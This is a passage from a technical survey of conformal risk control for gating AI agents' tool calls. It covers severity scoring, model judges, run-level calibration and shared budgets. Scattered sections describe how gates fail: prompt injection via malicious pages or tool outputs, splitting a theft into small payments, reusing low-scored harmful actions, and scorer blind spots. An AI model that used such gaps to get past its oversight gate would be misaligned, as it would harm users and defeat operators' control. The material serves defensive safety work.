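When there are thousands of calibration cases to grade, the grader will often be a language model. Owiredu-Ashley tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges. A rule-based program had already graded a larger set of agent runs from their tool calls. The test used 188 of these runs: all 94 that the program had placed above level 0, and 94 drawn at random from level 0.

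Each judge worked alone and received the definitions of the levels and a plain account of the run, which listed each tool call, a summary of its arguments and whether it succeeded. The account left out words such as "reversible" and "privilege", so the judge had to infer those properties from the actions.

The three judges agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha for ranked categories was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Individually, the judges matched the program's level exactly in 86% to 97% of runs, and their errors averaged 0.08 to 0.35 levels. They rated severity too high more often than too low, mainly because they mistook harmless messages to outsiders for harmful ones.

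But all three judges graded every escalating chain as level 4 instead of level 6. The sample had only three of these chains, along with one run at level 5, 79 at level 4, 11 at level 3 and none at levels 1 or 2. Since 173 of the 188 runs were at level 0 or level 4, the high agreement is mostly evidence that the judges can tell those two levels apart. It is weak evidence that they can grade the top of the scale accurately, where most of the harm may be.

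How much the missed chains matter depends on the score an operator gives each level. Suppose a judge misgrades only those three runs. If the score is the level itself, the total over the 188 runs falls from 372 to 366, a loss of less than 2%. If each level scores ten times as much as the one below (with level 0 still scoring 0), the total falls from 3,901,000 to 931,000, a loss of 76%. The judges' tendency to grade too high would not offset this loss, because that would take 297 harmless runs misgraded as level 4. An agreement statistic for ranks cannot reveal the problem, because it ignores how much worse one level is than another.

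The judges may not be entirely to blame. In Owiredu-Ashley's example of a chain, the agent sends data to an outside address and then deletes the sent message. In the tool table, an external email is level 4 and a deletion is level 3, so a judge looking for rising severity might reasonably not find it. The comparison also tests only whether the judges and the program apply the same rubric in the same way, since none of them measured harm.

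### Fixed weights for tools

A simpler approach gives each tool a fixed number. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, do this as part of a proposal for how banks could keep a register of their AI agents:

| Type of tool | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | Querying a data warehouse |
| Reads external data | 1.0 | Market data feed |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 | Writing a draft |
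| Makes irreversible changes | 5.0 | Wire transfer |

These weights are numbers rather than labels, so one can add them up, but it is less clear whether the sums mean anything. The weights span only a factor of ten, so ten mistaken internal reads would count as much as one mistaken wire transfer, whereas the office agent's errors span a factor of 10,000. A weight assigned to a tool also doesn't reflect how the agent uses it, so a transfer of $10 gets the same 5.0 as a transfer of $10 million.

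The narrow range of weights causes trouble even in their intended use, rating whole agents by adding up the weights of the tools they can call. In a simulated register of 17 agents, one that indexes logs and documents scores 30 because it has 60 read-only tools, while one that executes trades scores 13. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the total at 20, a value they chose for the simulation, but the indexer still ranks higher. They get a sensible order by blending the tool score with the product of two ratings, one for the agent's possible impact and one for its autonomy. The indexer then scores 9.2 and the trading agent 35.2.

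Fixed weights in a lookup table take little compute and anyone can inspect them. A malicious web page also can't lower them, though it might manipulate a model judge into giving a lower score. An operator who wants these advantages in CRC could keep the table but fill it with estimated costs, and let the entry for a payment depend on the amount.

### Probability, severity and reach

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, start from a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the loan that the bank fails to recover times the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, propose a counterpart for agents:

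expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

An action's blast radius is what it can reach, such as a number of accounts or records. Severity is the size of the harm that remains after any recovery, calculated as magnitude × (1 − ψ). Here ψ is the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected, so ψ is 0 for an irreversible action.

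Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of misdirecting a batch of three payments of $10,000 each. The company has an 80% chance of noticing in time and, if it does, a 50% chance of recovering the money, so ψ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Severity is then $10,000 × (1 − 0.4) = $6,000 per payment, and the expected harm is 0.01 × $6,000 × 3 = $180.

Unlike a ranking, this product is in real units. In CRC, however, the severity score of an action labelled harmful should be severity times reach, without the probability. The calibration data already reflect how often harm occurs, because harmless actions score 0 and the rule averages over all cases. If one batch in a hundred goes wrong and the operator scores it $180 rather than $18,000, the probability is counted twice and the average comes out at $1.80 instead of $180. The full product belongs in the gate's risk score, where it helps to rank actions that have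 not yet run.

A second mistake is to estimate expected harm by multiplying the average of each factor. The conditions that make an agent likely to do harm, such as someone manipulating it, can also make the harm larger and harder to detect. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent. In 3% of them, an adversary made harmful actions more likely, cut the chance of recovery and widened the harm's reach, all at once. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. The adversarial sessions made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The parameters are illustrative, so the factor of two is only an example. CRC avoids this mistake as long as the operator computes the harm of each calibration case separately before the rule averages them.

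### Money, health and harms without a common unit

Dollars are the natural scale for financial harm. An extra dollar is the same added loss anywhere on the scale, zero means no loss, and accounts often record what an error cost. Health economists have comparable units for injuries, such as the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction of that. The crash-cost scale that Rafe and Das used for injured drivers expresses every injury as a share of the cost of a death, so its scores can also be added.

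Such units are additive by construction, but that does not make them the right measure of severity. A $10,000 loss is a nuisance for a large company and a disaster for a poor household, yet both add the same amount to a total in dollars. Operators can weight losses by who bears them, but the scale then depends on the weights.

Agents can also do several kinds of harm at once. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between a dollar, an exposed customer record and a compliance breach, and that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They treat harm as a list of separate quantities instead of a single number.

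CRC can handle this the same way it handles levels without numbers. The operator sets separate budgets for money, exposed records and breaches, runs CRC for each, and uses the most cautious of the three thresholds. All three bounds then hold at once, each on its own average. Someone still has to make a value judgement about how many exposed records per thousand actions are tolerable, but that decision is explicit, and a reduction in one kind of harm cannot offset an excess in another.

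### How AI companies rate tool calls

In 2025 and 2026, the companies that build the leading agents published several accounts of how they rate the risk of agents' actions. Most use ordered labels. According to the summary in *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on reversibility, level of access and financial impact.

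OpenAI lets a second model rate the risk of individual actions by its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the restricted environment in which Codex normally works. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorization from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions.

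The reviewer assesses authorization separately from risk, and a severity-weighted loss needs the same separation. The risk level describes how bad the consequence could be, while authorization helps determine whether the action is an error. An operator who used the risk level alone as the loss would assign a high loss to a large, irrevocable payment even when the user had ordered it.

Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, rates whole uses of an agent rather than single actions. It recommends asking, among other things, what untrusted content the agent reads, whether it can write as well as read, on whose behalf it acts, and how large its blast radius is. The rubrics for single actions cover much the same properties.

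Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. The company's model Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Automated checks of system health averaged 1.1, meeting reminders 1.7, cryptocurrency trades 2.2, fixes to live web applications 3.6, and showing patients' medical records 4.4.

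A rating of 1 on this scale means no consequences, so the ratio between two raw ratings doesn't measure relative risk. The trades' rating is twice that of the health checks, but subtracting 1 from each, so that zero means no harm, makes the trades 12 times as risky (1.2 against 0.1). Even that figure assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, which the method doesn't ensure, because Claude used its general judgement and had no fixed criteria for each number. Anthropic describes the scores as better suited to comparing actions with one another than to interpreting any single score in absolute terms. That is reasonable for a survey, but an average used in CRC has to meet a higher standard.

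The survey also suggests that serious cases are rare. Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and that group includes ordinary actions such as emailing a customer. A calibration set of 1,000 similar calls would contain about eight irreversible actions, most of them probably harmless.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same scarcity in OpenAI's internal traffic. It contained too few dangerous cases for a safety test, so the developers of the Codex reviewer also used artificial ones. This is a sensible way to test whether a reviewer recognises danger, but an operator cannot simply add artificial cases to a calibration set, because the set would then not be exchangeable with ordinary work. The operator could use the artificial cases to train the risk model or to practise scoring, and take the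 calibration cases from real use.

### Severity before and after the action

Some of these scores are forecasts made before an action runs, and others describe what happened afterwards. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds to study agents that operate a computer. Before a run, several model judges score the severity of a possible harm from 0 to 100. After the run, another model reads a summary of what the agent did and grades the harm as none, minimal, low, medium, high or critical.

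A gate has to decide before an action runs, so it can only use a forecast of the action's severity. Calibration needs the severity observed afterwards, because the loss in Theorem 1 is the harm that an action does if it runs. If the operator substitutes a forecast, the theorem bounds the average forecast rather than the average harm.

The substitution is especially risky when the same model produces both the gate's risk scores and the calibration labels. Suppose the model fails to detect one type of fraudulent invoice. It gives these invoices low risk scores, so the gate lets the payments through, and low severity scores, so they add little or no measured loss to the calibration data. The operator sees an average loss well within the budget, and collecting more data labelled by the same model will not change that.

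Severity cannot be observed when a person stopped the action. The operator can replay the action in an isolated copy of the environment, but a copy of an email system does not show how a real customer would have reacted. Leaving out stopped actions is worse, because the calibration set would then lack the cases that looked most dangerous. The best available label for a stopped action may be a careful estimate by someone who did not rely on the gate's risk score.

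Harm can also take months to appear. A leaked password does no harm until someone uses it, so an operator who stops recording harm after a week will score many serious errors as harmless. The scores will then understate harm, much as the Texas crash records under-report injuries.

Luck also affects observed severity. If a file of customer data goes to a wrong address and nobody opens it, the observed harm is zero. The guarantee still holds, because lucky and unlucky cases balance out on average. But when serious harm follows only rarely, the average over a modest calibration set is very noisy. Scoring each such leak by its expected harm would reduce the noise, and the bound on average harm would still hold as long as the estimates are right on average for each type of action. Checking that condition requires observed outcomes.

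### How scoring errors affect the guarantee

Suppose that the scores are imperfect, but that the true harm of an action is never more than c times its score. If the gate stops the new action, both the true loss and the scored loss are 0. If the gate runs it, the true loss is at most c times the scored loss. Taking expectations and applying Theorem 1 gives

E[true harm from the new action] ≤ c · E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ cα.

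If the budget α is $0.10 per action and the scores are too low by at most a factor of c = 3, expected harm is at most $0.30 per action. An operator who knows c can restore the $0.10 limit by calibrating with a budget of α/c, or about $0.033. Scores that are too high never break the bound, but they make the gate stop more actions than necessary.

A compressed scale leads to a large c. Suppose the operator converts the fixed tool weights to dollars so that a mistaken internal read, with a weight of 0.5, has a score of $1. A mistaken wire transfer then has a score of $10. If the transfer actually costs $10,000, c is 1,000, and a budget of $0.10 guarantees only that expected harm is at most $100 per action.

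The worst-scored action determines c, however rare it is. If a single type of harmful action has a score of 0, no value of c is large enough. It is often more useful to set such cases apart, as Rafe and Das did with wrong injury labels. If the true harm is at most c times the score except in a share δ of proposed actions, and never exceeds M dollars even there, then

E[true harm from the new action] ≤ cα + δM.

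Suppose the scores are accurate (c = 1) except for one action in 100,000, which does $1,000,000 of harm but has a score near zero. With a budget of $5 per action, the operator believes that expected harm is at most $5. The badly scored actions add $1,000,000/100,000 = $10 of expected harm per action, twice the budget, so the true limit is $15. The scores are right for 99.999% of actions, so no ordinary measure of accuracy would reveal the problem.

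Tightening the budget is a poor remedy. The calibration data contain almost no loss from these actions, so they have little effect on the threshold CRC chooses, and a threshold strict enough to stop them may also stop a great many harmless actions. A larger calibration set does not help either if it repeats the scoring error.

The operator could look for the errors by having experts check a random sample of low-scored actions. If n independent checks find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 checks with no errors, that limit is 3 in 10,000. If each error causes $1,000,000 of harm, the hidden harm could still average up to $300 per action. Lowering that figure to $5 would take about 600,000 checks with no errors.

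Another option is to set a minimum score for certain kinds of action, similar to the rule in *AgentTrust* that an irreversible action is at least high-risk. Suppose every irreversible action scores at least $1,000, whether or not anyone has found it harmful. If none of them can do more than $1,000,000 of harm, their c is at most 1,000. But if 0.8% of proposed actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's survey, letting all of them run would add at least 0.008 × $1,000 = $8 of scored harm per proposed action. Under a $5 budget, the gate would have to stop at least three in eight irreversible actions, including many emails that customers were waiting for. Even then, with c = 1,000, the guaranteed limit would be as high as $5,000 per action.

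Errors in both directions can partly cancel. For any scores, the expected true harm equals the expected scored harm plus the average amount by which the scores of the actions that run understate the true harm. Overstated scores reduce this shortfall and understated ones increase it, in proportion to the size of the error in dollars. An operator checking a scoring method should therefore estimate the shortfall in dollars and spend most of the effort on actions that could do great harm but have low scores. The share of correct labels and the agreement between judges are both poor guides. In the case of the million-dollar action, three judges could agree on every score and all miss the same $10.

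## Harm that builds up over several actions

Theorem 1 limits the expected loss on one new case, and the operator decides what counts as a case. For agents, it has so far been one proposed action. But an agent that closes a company's monthly accounts may take hundreds of actions, and a limit that is strict for one of them can be loose for the whole job. If each action does harm with probability h, independently of the others, then a run of T actions does some harm with probability

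1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

For h = 0.1% and T = 500, this probability is about 39%. Nagaraj and Lee use the formula to show how risk compounds as an agent works longer without review. They describe the growth as faster than proportional, but it is slightly slower. Doubling the number of actions to 1,000 raises the probability to 63%, which is less than double.

The 39% also depends on the actions being independent. If harm instead comes in bursts, because one malicious web page can turn an agent against its user for 50 actions in a row, the same 0.1% rate per action means that only one run in 100 does harm, with 50 harmful actions in that run. The expected number of harmful actions is 0.5 per run either way. A limit on expected harm per action therefore also limits the expected total for a run of known length, but it doesn't determine how many runs do harm.

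The operator could treat a whole run as one case, or a whole deployment, meaning everything a company's agents do over some period. Larger cases capture more of the harm that matters, but there are fewer of them. A log of 500,000 actions might contain 1,000 runs and cover one deployment. A 0.1% limit on 0-or-1 losses requires at least 999 cases, so this log has plenty of actions, barely enough runs, and far too few deployments.

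A case can also be only part of an action, such as one field in a tool call. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* calibrates separately for each type of field, such as the recipient or the account number, because the average risk over all fields can stay within its limit even when the risk on the few dangerous fields is too high.

### A limit on each action

CORA, the gate for phone agents by Feng and colleagues, applies the 0-or-1 loss to single actions, so CRC limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. In a test on held-out actions with a 5% budget, CRC set the gate to run every action with a risk score up to 0.952. The gate ran 89.95% of the actions, and 2.42% of all 1,075 actions were both harmful and executed.

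That is only half the budget. If the calibration actions had resembled the test actions and few scores had been tied, the figure should have been close to 5%, so one of these conditions probably failed, in this case leaving the result below the budget. In another test at the same cut-off, 5.67% of actions were both harmful and executed, which exceeded the budget. More actions ran in that test, 93.30% of the total, probably because the second model, which reviews what the gate stops, let some of them through. CRC calibrates only the gate and gives no guarantee for decisions made after it.

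Feng and colleagues also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. On the harmful tasks, CORA ran 79.8% of proposed actions, and 4.37% of proposed actions were harmful and ran. Seven alternatives ran between 37.5% and 54.6% of actions, with harm rates from 0.40% for GPT-5 to 24.37% for keyword rules. CORA's advantage is letting many more actions run at a moderate rate of harm. It is less certain that the extra actions complete more tasks. On 20 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, adding CORA to the phone agent AutoGLM raised the number completed from six to eight. Theorem 1 does not cover the Phone-Harm results, because people wrote those tasks separately from the calibration data.

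Every harmful task in Phone-Harm has a risk level (medium, high or critical), but the loss doesn't use it, so a misdirected message counts as much as an emptied account. An operator could fix this with severity scores.

The labels treat each action in isolation, which is harder to fix. The annotators judged an action from the user's goal, the current screen and the action itself, without seeing what happened next. The benchmark also contains only tasks where a single step reveals the harm. These choices make the labels clear, but they exclude harm that arises from a combination of steps. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes how someone can split a harmful aim into requests and actions that each look plausible.

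### A limit on each run

Suppose an agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note, and later emails the note to an outsider. Each action is ordinary, but together they leak private data. Yu and colleagues designed G-CARB for cases like this one. Its gate scores each proposed action and ends the run at the first one that scores too high. A harm record covers everything that ran before that point and lists any leaks of private data and any financial, irreversible, social or security harms. The loss for the run is 1 if any of these occurred, even if the agent later repaired the damage.

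To calibrate, the operator takes past runs that had no gate, cuts each one off where the gate would have stopped it, and checks the record up to that point. A more cautious gate stops a run sooner, and a shorter run cannot contain more recorded harm. Theorem 1 therefore applies when each whole run counts as one case.

Yu and colleagues prove that the rate of harm per step can be low even when the rate per run is high. Suppose every run has K actions and only the last can do harm, with probability p. The harm rate within any run is then at most 1/K, so every run satisfies a per-step limit of 1/K even without a gate. With 50 actions per run and p = 30%, no run exceeds a 2% limit per step, although three runs in ten do harm.

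They found the same effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office-type tasks while some tool responses contain malicious instructions. The data were 984 runs from each of two open-weight models, which Yu and colleagues split at random into calibration and test halves 200 times. Their step-level method divides the harm in a run by the number of actions that ran and uses CRC to limit the result. The averages were:

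| Model | Budget | Harm per step | Runs with harm | Runs with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

Harm per run always exceeded the budget, even though harm per step never did. In three of the four rows, the step-level method did not change the share of runs with harm. With a 5% budget per run, G-CARB reduced that share to 3.5% for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3, but it had to stop about half of Qwen2.5's runs and 99% of Qwen3's to do so.

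Yu and colleagues compared G-CARB with their own step-level stand-in for CORA. The stand-in uses only the current action, while G-CARB also uses earlier ones, so the two methods differ in more than the unit. Nobody has independently checked the harm record for errors. Still, dilution is enough to explain the Qwen2.5 rows, where the ungated runs already met both per-step limits.

Calibrating on runs doesn't make the risk scores better at separating harmful runs from harmless ones. If both kinds produce the same scores up to the moment of sending an email, the gate blocks both at the same rate. Suppose 20% of runs would leak data in that email and the budget allows leaks in 5% of runs. The gate can then let through at most a quarter of the emails, so it blocks at least 75% of the harmless ones.

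G-CARB therefore traces which earlier records a proposed action draws on, through shared identifiers or copied text. In a constructed set of 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs, all the gates stopped every leak. A gate given only the current action also stopped two thirds of the harmless runs, one given the full history stopped a third, and G-CARB stopped none. On AgentDojo, however, randomly chosen earlier records worked about as well as the traced ones, so the benefit of tracing in ordinary use is unproven.

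### Combining severities over a run

Yu and colleagues' loss still counts a $1 error and a $10,000 error alike. To weight a run by severity, the operator has to combine the scores of its harmful events into one number. Compare a run that makes one $10,000 payment to a fraudster with a run that places 200 duplicate orders at $100 each:

| Loss for the run | One payment | 200 orders | Loss ceiling |
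|---|---|---|---|
| Largest severity | $10,000 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Sum | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 × the most actions a run can have |
| Sum, capped at $15,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

If the gate ends the run, making it more cautious never increases any of these losses, because stopping earlier only removes events. The largest severity and the capped sum are also bounded. The plain sum is bounded only if runs have a maximum length, and even then the bound can be very high, such as $5 million for runs of up to 500 actions.

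If the loss is the largest single severity, an attacker can reduce it to $100 by splitting a $10,000 theft into 100 payments of $100. A sum capped at $15,000 prevents this for totals up to the cap but ignores any harm above it, so a run that loses $1 million counts as $15,000. If total harm is the concern, the plain sum is the right measure, as long as the operator can accept its higher maximum loss.

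Some other natural ways to measure total loss break the conditions of Theorem 1. One is the average severity per executed action. If the only loss in a ten-action run is $100 at the second action, the average is $10, but a gate that stops the run after two actions raises it to $50. Another is net harm after repairs. If an agent deletes a file by mistake and would later restore it, a gate that stops the run in between makes the outcome worse.

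Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, use a formula from probability. If each step has a loss Rⱼ between 0 and 1, the loss for the run is

1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − R_T).

This combined value lies between the largest Rⱼ and their sum, and never exceeds 1. It suits probabilities of independent failures better than amounts of harm. For example, on a scale where 1 means $10,000, two losses of $5,000 combine to $7,500, although the total loss is $10,000.

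If the actions are harmless on their own, as in the certificate example, no formula that combines their individual scores will work. The operator has to score the leak itself as an event, and do the same for the escalating chains that Owiredu-Ashley's model judges scored too low.

### Several agents with one budget

Separate limits on each run can still fail when many agents react to the same event. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulates a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure a day and has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. A supplier's price alert prompts all of them to buy at once. Every order passes its local checks, yet the company exceeds its tolerance in all 300 simulations, with exposure averaging 2.4 times the tolerated amount. The local checks are enough with ten agents, but with 1,000 the exposure is 48 times the tolerated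 amount.

The remedy in the simulation is a shared account. For each order, it adds a cautious estimate of the money the company could not recover to a running total, and it blocks any order that would take the total over $250,000. With this account in place, exposure stayed within the limit in every simulation, although only 14% of the orders prompted by the alert went through. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a running budget to a single workflow and bases that budget on the tail of the workflow's cumulative cost.

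A shared account suits deployments better than CRC does, because it doesn't need a sample of past deployments. However, it relies on deducting the right amount for each action. If the deductions treat losses as independent when one event causes them all, or if someone misclassifies an action, real losses can exceed the limit before the account is used up. An operator could use CRC to control individual runs and a shared account to limit their combined harm.

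### Where exchangeability fails

Dependence between actions in a run undermines exchangeability for single actions and makes the calibration set less informative than its size suggests. If 10,000 calibration actions come from 100 runs, and all the actions in a run tend to go right or wrong together, they may carry little more information than 100 independent cases. Feng and colleagues keep all the actions of a run in the same data split. This prevents near-copies from appearing in both calibration and test data, but it does not make the actions exchangeable. Using whole runs as cases solves this problem, because Theorem 1 places no restriction on what happens inside a case.

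The runs themselves must still resemble past runs, and often they won't. A company may connect a new tool, or a website may change its layout. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, calculate what such changes can cost. They give each calibration case i a weight and prove that, for losses between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

α + B · Σ wᵢdᵢ.

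Here the normalised weights wᵢ sum to less than 1. The distance dᵢ is the largest change in the probability of any event, under the joint distribution of the data, when case i and the new case trade places. It is zero for exchangeable data.

The distances are multiplied by B, so they can add a lot to the bound for severity-weighted losses. With a ceiling B of $10,000, distances of only 0.01 can add almost $100, far more than a budget of $0.10. Giving recent cases more weight can reduce the distances, but it also shrinks the effective sample. In one experiment, Farinhas and colleagues cut the weight by 1% for each step back in time. The weights then add up to at most 99, however long the record, so CRC's correction for the unseen case is at least B/100, or another $100.

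If the operator knows how the mix of cases has changed, reweighting can be more precise. Feng and colleagues suggest weights based on how often each app appears. If an app accounts for 1% of calibration actions and 10% of new ones, each of its calibration cases counts ten times. Aldirawi and colleagues point out that large weights may require larger calibration samples. Reweighting doesn't work for a new app, because it has no calibration cases.

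Adversaries look for whatever the calibration data lack. An attacker who finds one harmful action with a low risk score can repeat it, and the earlier rate of harm is then a poor guide to the new one.

The gate can also change the data. Yu and colleagues' replay is accurate only if the gate does nothing the agent can see until it ends the run. A gate like CORA's can make the agent reconsider, which changes what the agent does next, and logs collected without the gate don't contain those actions. The operator needs runs collected with the gate in place, but the agent's behaviour in those runs may depend on the threshold.

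Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, approach this circular problem gradually. Their method starts at a setting with zero loss, collects data there, and loosens the threshold a little at a time. It moves from λ_old to a less cautious λ_new only if

measured loss at λ_new + sampling margin + τ · (λ_old − λ_new) ≤ α.

The last term allows for the change in behaviour that the new threshold may cause. With α = 0.10, a sampling margin of 0.02 and τ = 0.5, the threshold can move by at most 0.16 in one step, even if the measured loss is zero. With high probability, every threshold along the way is then within budget, provided τ exceeds the fastest rate at which the losses respond to the threshold. The operator has to choose τ from knowledge of the domain. A bank may be able to estimate this rate for loan applicants, the example that Li and colleagues test. The rate is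 much harder to estimate for attackers, who may change tactics abruptly once they discover the threshold.

### Calibrating on whole runs as conditions change

ToolChain-CRC also treats each run as one case, but it accepts or rejects the run as a whole. It is meant for agents that look up documents, call tools, then give an answer. Each step receives a risk score, the formula above combines the scores, and CRC sets the highest combined score at which the system releases the answer. If complete runs are exchangeable, the expected loss is within budget however much the steps depend on each other. This works for an answer the system can hold back, but not for a payment already sent in step three. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run early, but its guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed harm.

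For changing conditions, the method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones. With high probability, the expected loss is then at most α plus L times the distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs. L is an assumed limit on how fast risk can change with that distance. The calibration must also leave a sampling margin of

√(log(m/δ) / (2n_eff)),

where m is the number of candidate thresholds, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and n_eff is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative.

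In a live test on public text passages, Opoku and Banahene set a loss budget of 0.08 and made retrieval and tool use harder halfway through. Calibrating on the final answer alone gave a loss of 0.355. Calibrating on whole runs without adapting to the change gave 0.229, still above the budget. ToolChain-CRC achieved 0.055, but it intervened in 86.4% of the tasks. The paper averages the loss over all tasks, including those where the system intervened, so roughly 40% of the answers ToolChain-CRC released came from runs with a failure.

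The theory does not explain this success. The test had an n_eff of about 321, and with 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the sampling margin alone would be 0.109, more than the whole budget. On another benchmark, the estimated allowance for sampling and drift together had a median of 0.675, while the observed loss was 0.003. Even that estimate may be too low, because it measures drift by the distance between the average features of the two sets of runs, which can never exceed the distance in the theorem and may be far smaller. Opoku and Banahene present the estimate as a warning signal rather than a certificate, which seems right.

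### When the agent itself changes

Developers often retrain an agent, which changes how it acts and makes old calibration data less relevant. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use the agent's action probabilities, which are known even when the consequences of its actions are not. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. They start from a safe policy, one whose expected loss is known to be within budget. They then cap the new policy's probability for each action at β times its probability under the safe policy, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

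Suppose the safe policy emails outsiders in 1% of situations and the new one would do so in 20%. With β = 5, the cap reduces the 20% to 5%, and rescaling brings it to about 5.9%. To choose β, the method reweights past losses by how much more or less likely the capped policy is to take each action. It then loosens the cap step by step as long as the weighted average, with an allowance for the unseen case, stays within budget.

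The resulting expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced. The losses need not fall with caution, but they must be bounded. The situations that the agent meets must also keep the same distribution, so the method covers changes in the agent but not new tools, redesigned websites or new attacks.

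Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecular design. Without control, over 80% of the proposals soon broke the design constraints, while the method kept violations near the chosen level. These experiments did not involve agents that send emails or spend money.

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, identify two gaps in the guarantee. First, it requires exact weights, which involve every possible ordering of the data (more than 10¹⁸ for 20 cases), and no theorem relates the approximation used in practice to those weights. Second, like CRC's guarantee, it holds only on average over calibration sets. Guo and colleagues offer a faster approximation and a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, but that limit holds only as the number of rounds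 grows, so it gives little assurance in the first few.

Both papers consider one action per situation. Over a run, the factors for each action multiply, so with a cap of β = 5 on a run of 100 actions, the new policy can raise each action's probability by only about 1.6% on average. A much looser cap would allow more change, but a few past runs could then receive very large weights and almost entirely determine the estimate of expected harm.

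## The largest possible loss and the calibration data it demands

CRC adds the largest possible loss, B, to the calibration losses to allow for the unseen case. This has little effect when every error counts as 1, but with severity scores, B alone can use up the total loss allowed.

If the gate lets no harm through in the calibration data, the rule reduces to B/(n + 1) ≤ α, or

n + 1 ≥ B/α.

For the office agent, the largest possible loss B is $10,000, so a budget of $5 per action requires n + 1 to be at least 2,000, or at least 1,999 calibration cases. If the operator has fewer, the gate stops everything. With exactly 1,999, the observed losses must add up to zero, so the gate has to stop every harmful action among them, even the $1 invitations.

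More data leaves room for some observed loss. The total can be as high as (n + 1)α − B:

| Calibration cases | Loss allowed if B = $10,000 | Loss allowed if B = $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,999 | $0 | None: the gate stops everything |
| 9,999 | $40,000 | None: the gate stops everything |
| 199,999 | $990,000 | $0 |

With 9,999 calibration cases and the lower ceiling, the gate can let through four fraudulent payments or 400 duplicate orders. If the operator realises that the agent could also delete a database worth $1,000,000, the minimum number of calibration cases rises to 199,999.

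Treating a whole run as one case does not change the ratio B/α, but it can greatly increase the data the operator has to collect. For runs of up to 500 actions with losses added up, the largest possible loss is $5 million. A budget of $2,500 per run still allows $5 per action, and B/α is still 2,000. The operator now needs 1,999 runs, which could contain almost a million actions.

Data are often scarcest for the most dangerous actions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* calibrates each type of field in a tool call separately and counts every error as 1, so a type with n calibration examples can meet no budget below 1/(n + 1). Its calibration sets contained 145 to 531 target fields (such as recipients), depending on the model, which is enough for a 1% budget. But they contained at most 22 credential fields, and sometimes none. The smallest budget that credentials could meet averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and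 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The method therefore calibrates rare high-risk fields as one pool, which bounds the pool's average loss but not the loss for credentials alone.

### A guarantee for the calibration set at hand

A calibration sample of the minimum size still guarantees the budget only on average across samples. Suppose the agent makes a $10,000 error in one action out of 1,000, which costs an average of $10 per action without a gate. About 14% of samples of 1,999 actions contain no such error. An operator with one of these samples would let every action run, and the expected loss would be twice the budget.

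*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) offers a guarantee about the operator's own calibration sample. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration draws, the true expected loss at the chosen setting is at most α. The paper's opening example weights losses by severity. A system that lists possible diagnoses for a brain scan has a loss of 100 if it omits a stroke and 0.1 if it omits a normal result.

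The method computes an upper confidence bound on the expected loss at each λ. It then picks the least cautious λ for which the bound is below α at that setting and every more cautious one. The same data can be used to compute the bounds and choose λ because expected loss never rises with caution. The chosen λ can have an expected loss above α only if the bound is too low at the point where the true expected loss crosses α, which happens with probability at most δ. The calibration cases must be independent draws from one distribution.

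How much data this takes depends heavily on the confidence bound. The simplest one, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin to the average calibration loss of

B · √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

If the largest possible loss B is $10,000, the operator needs about 4.6 million cases to reduce the margin to $5 at 90% confidence. With a budget α of $5, the observed loss would then have to be zero. The number of cases needed grows with the square of B/α, so raising B to $1,000,000 would require 46 billion cases.

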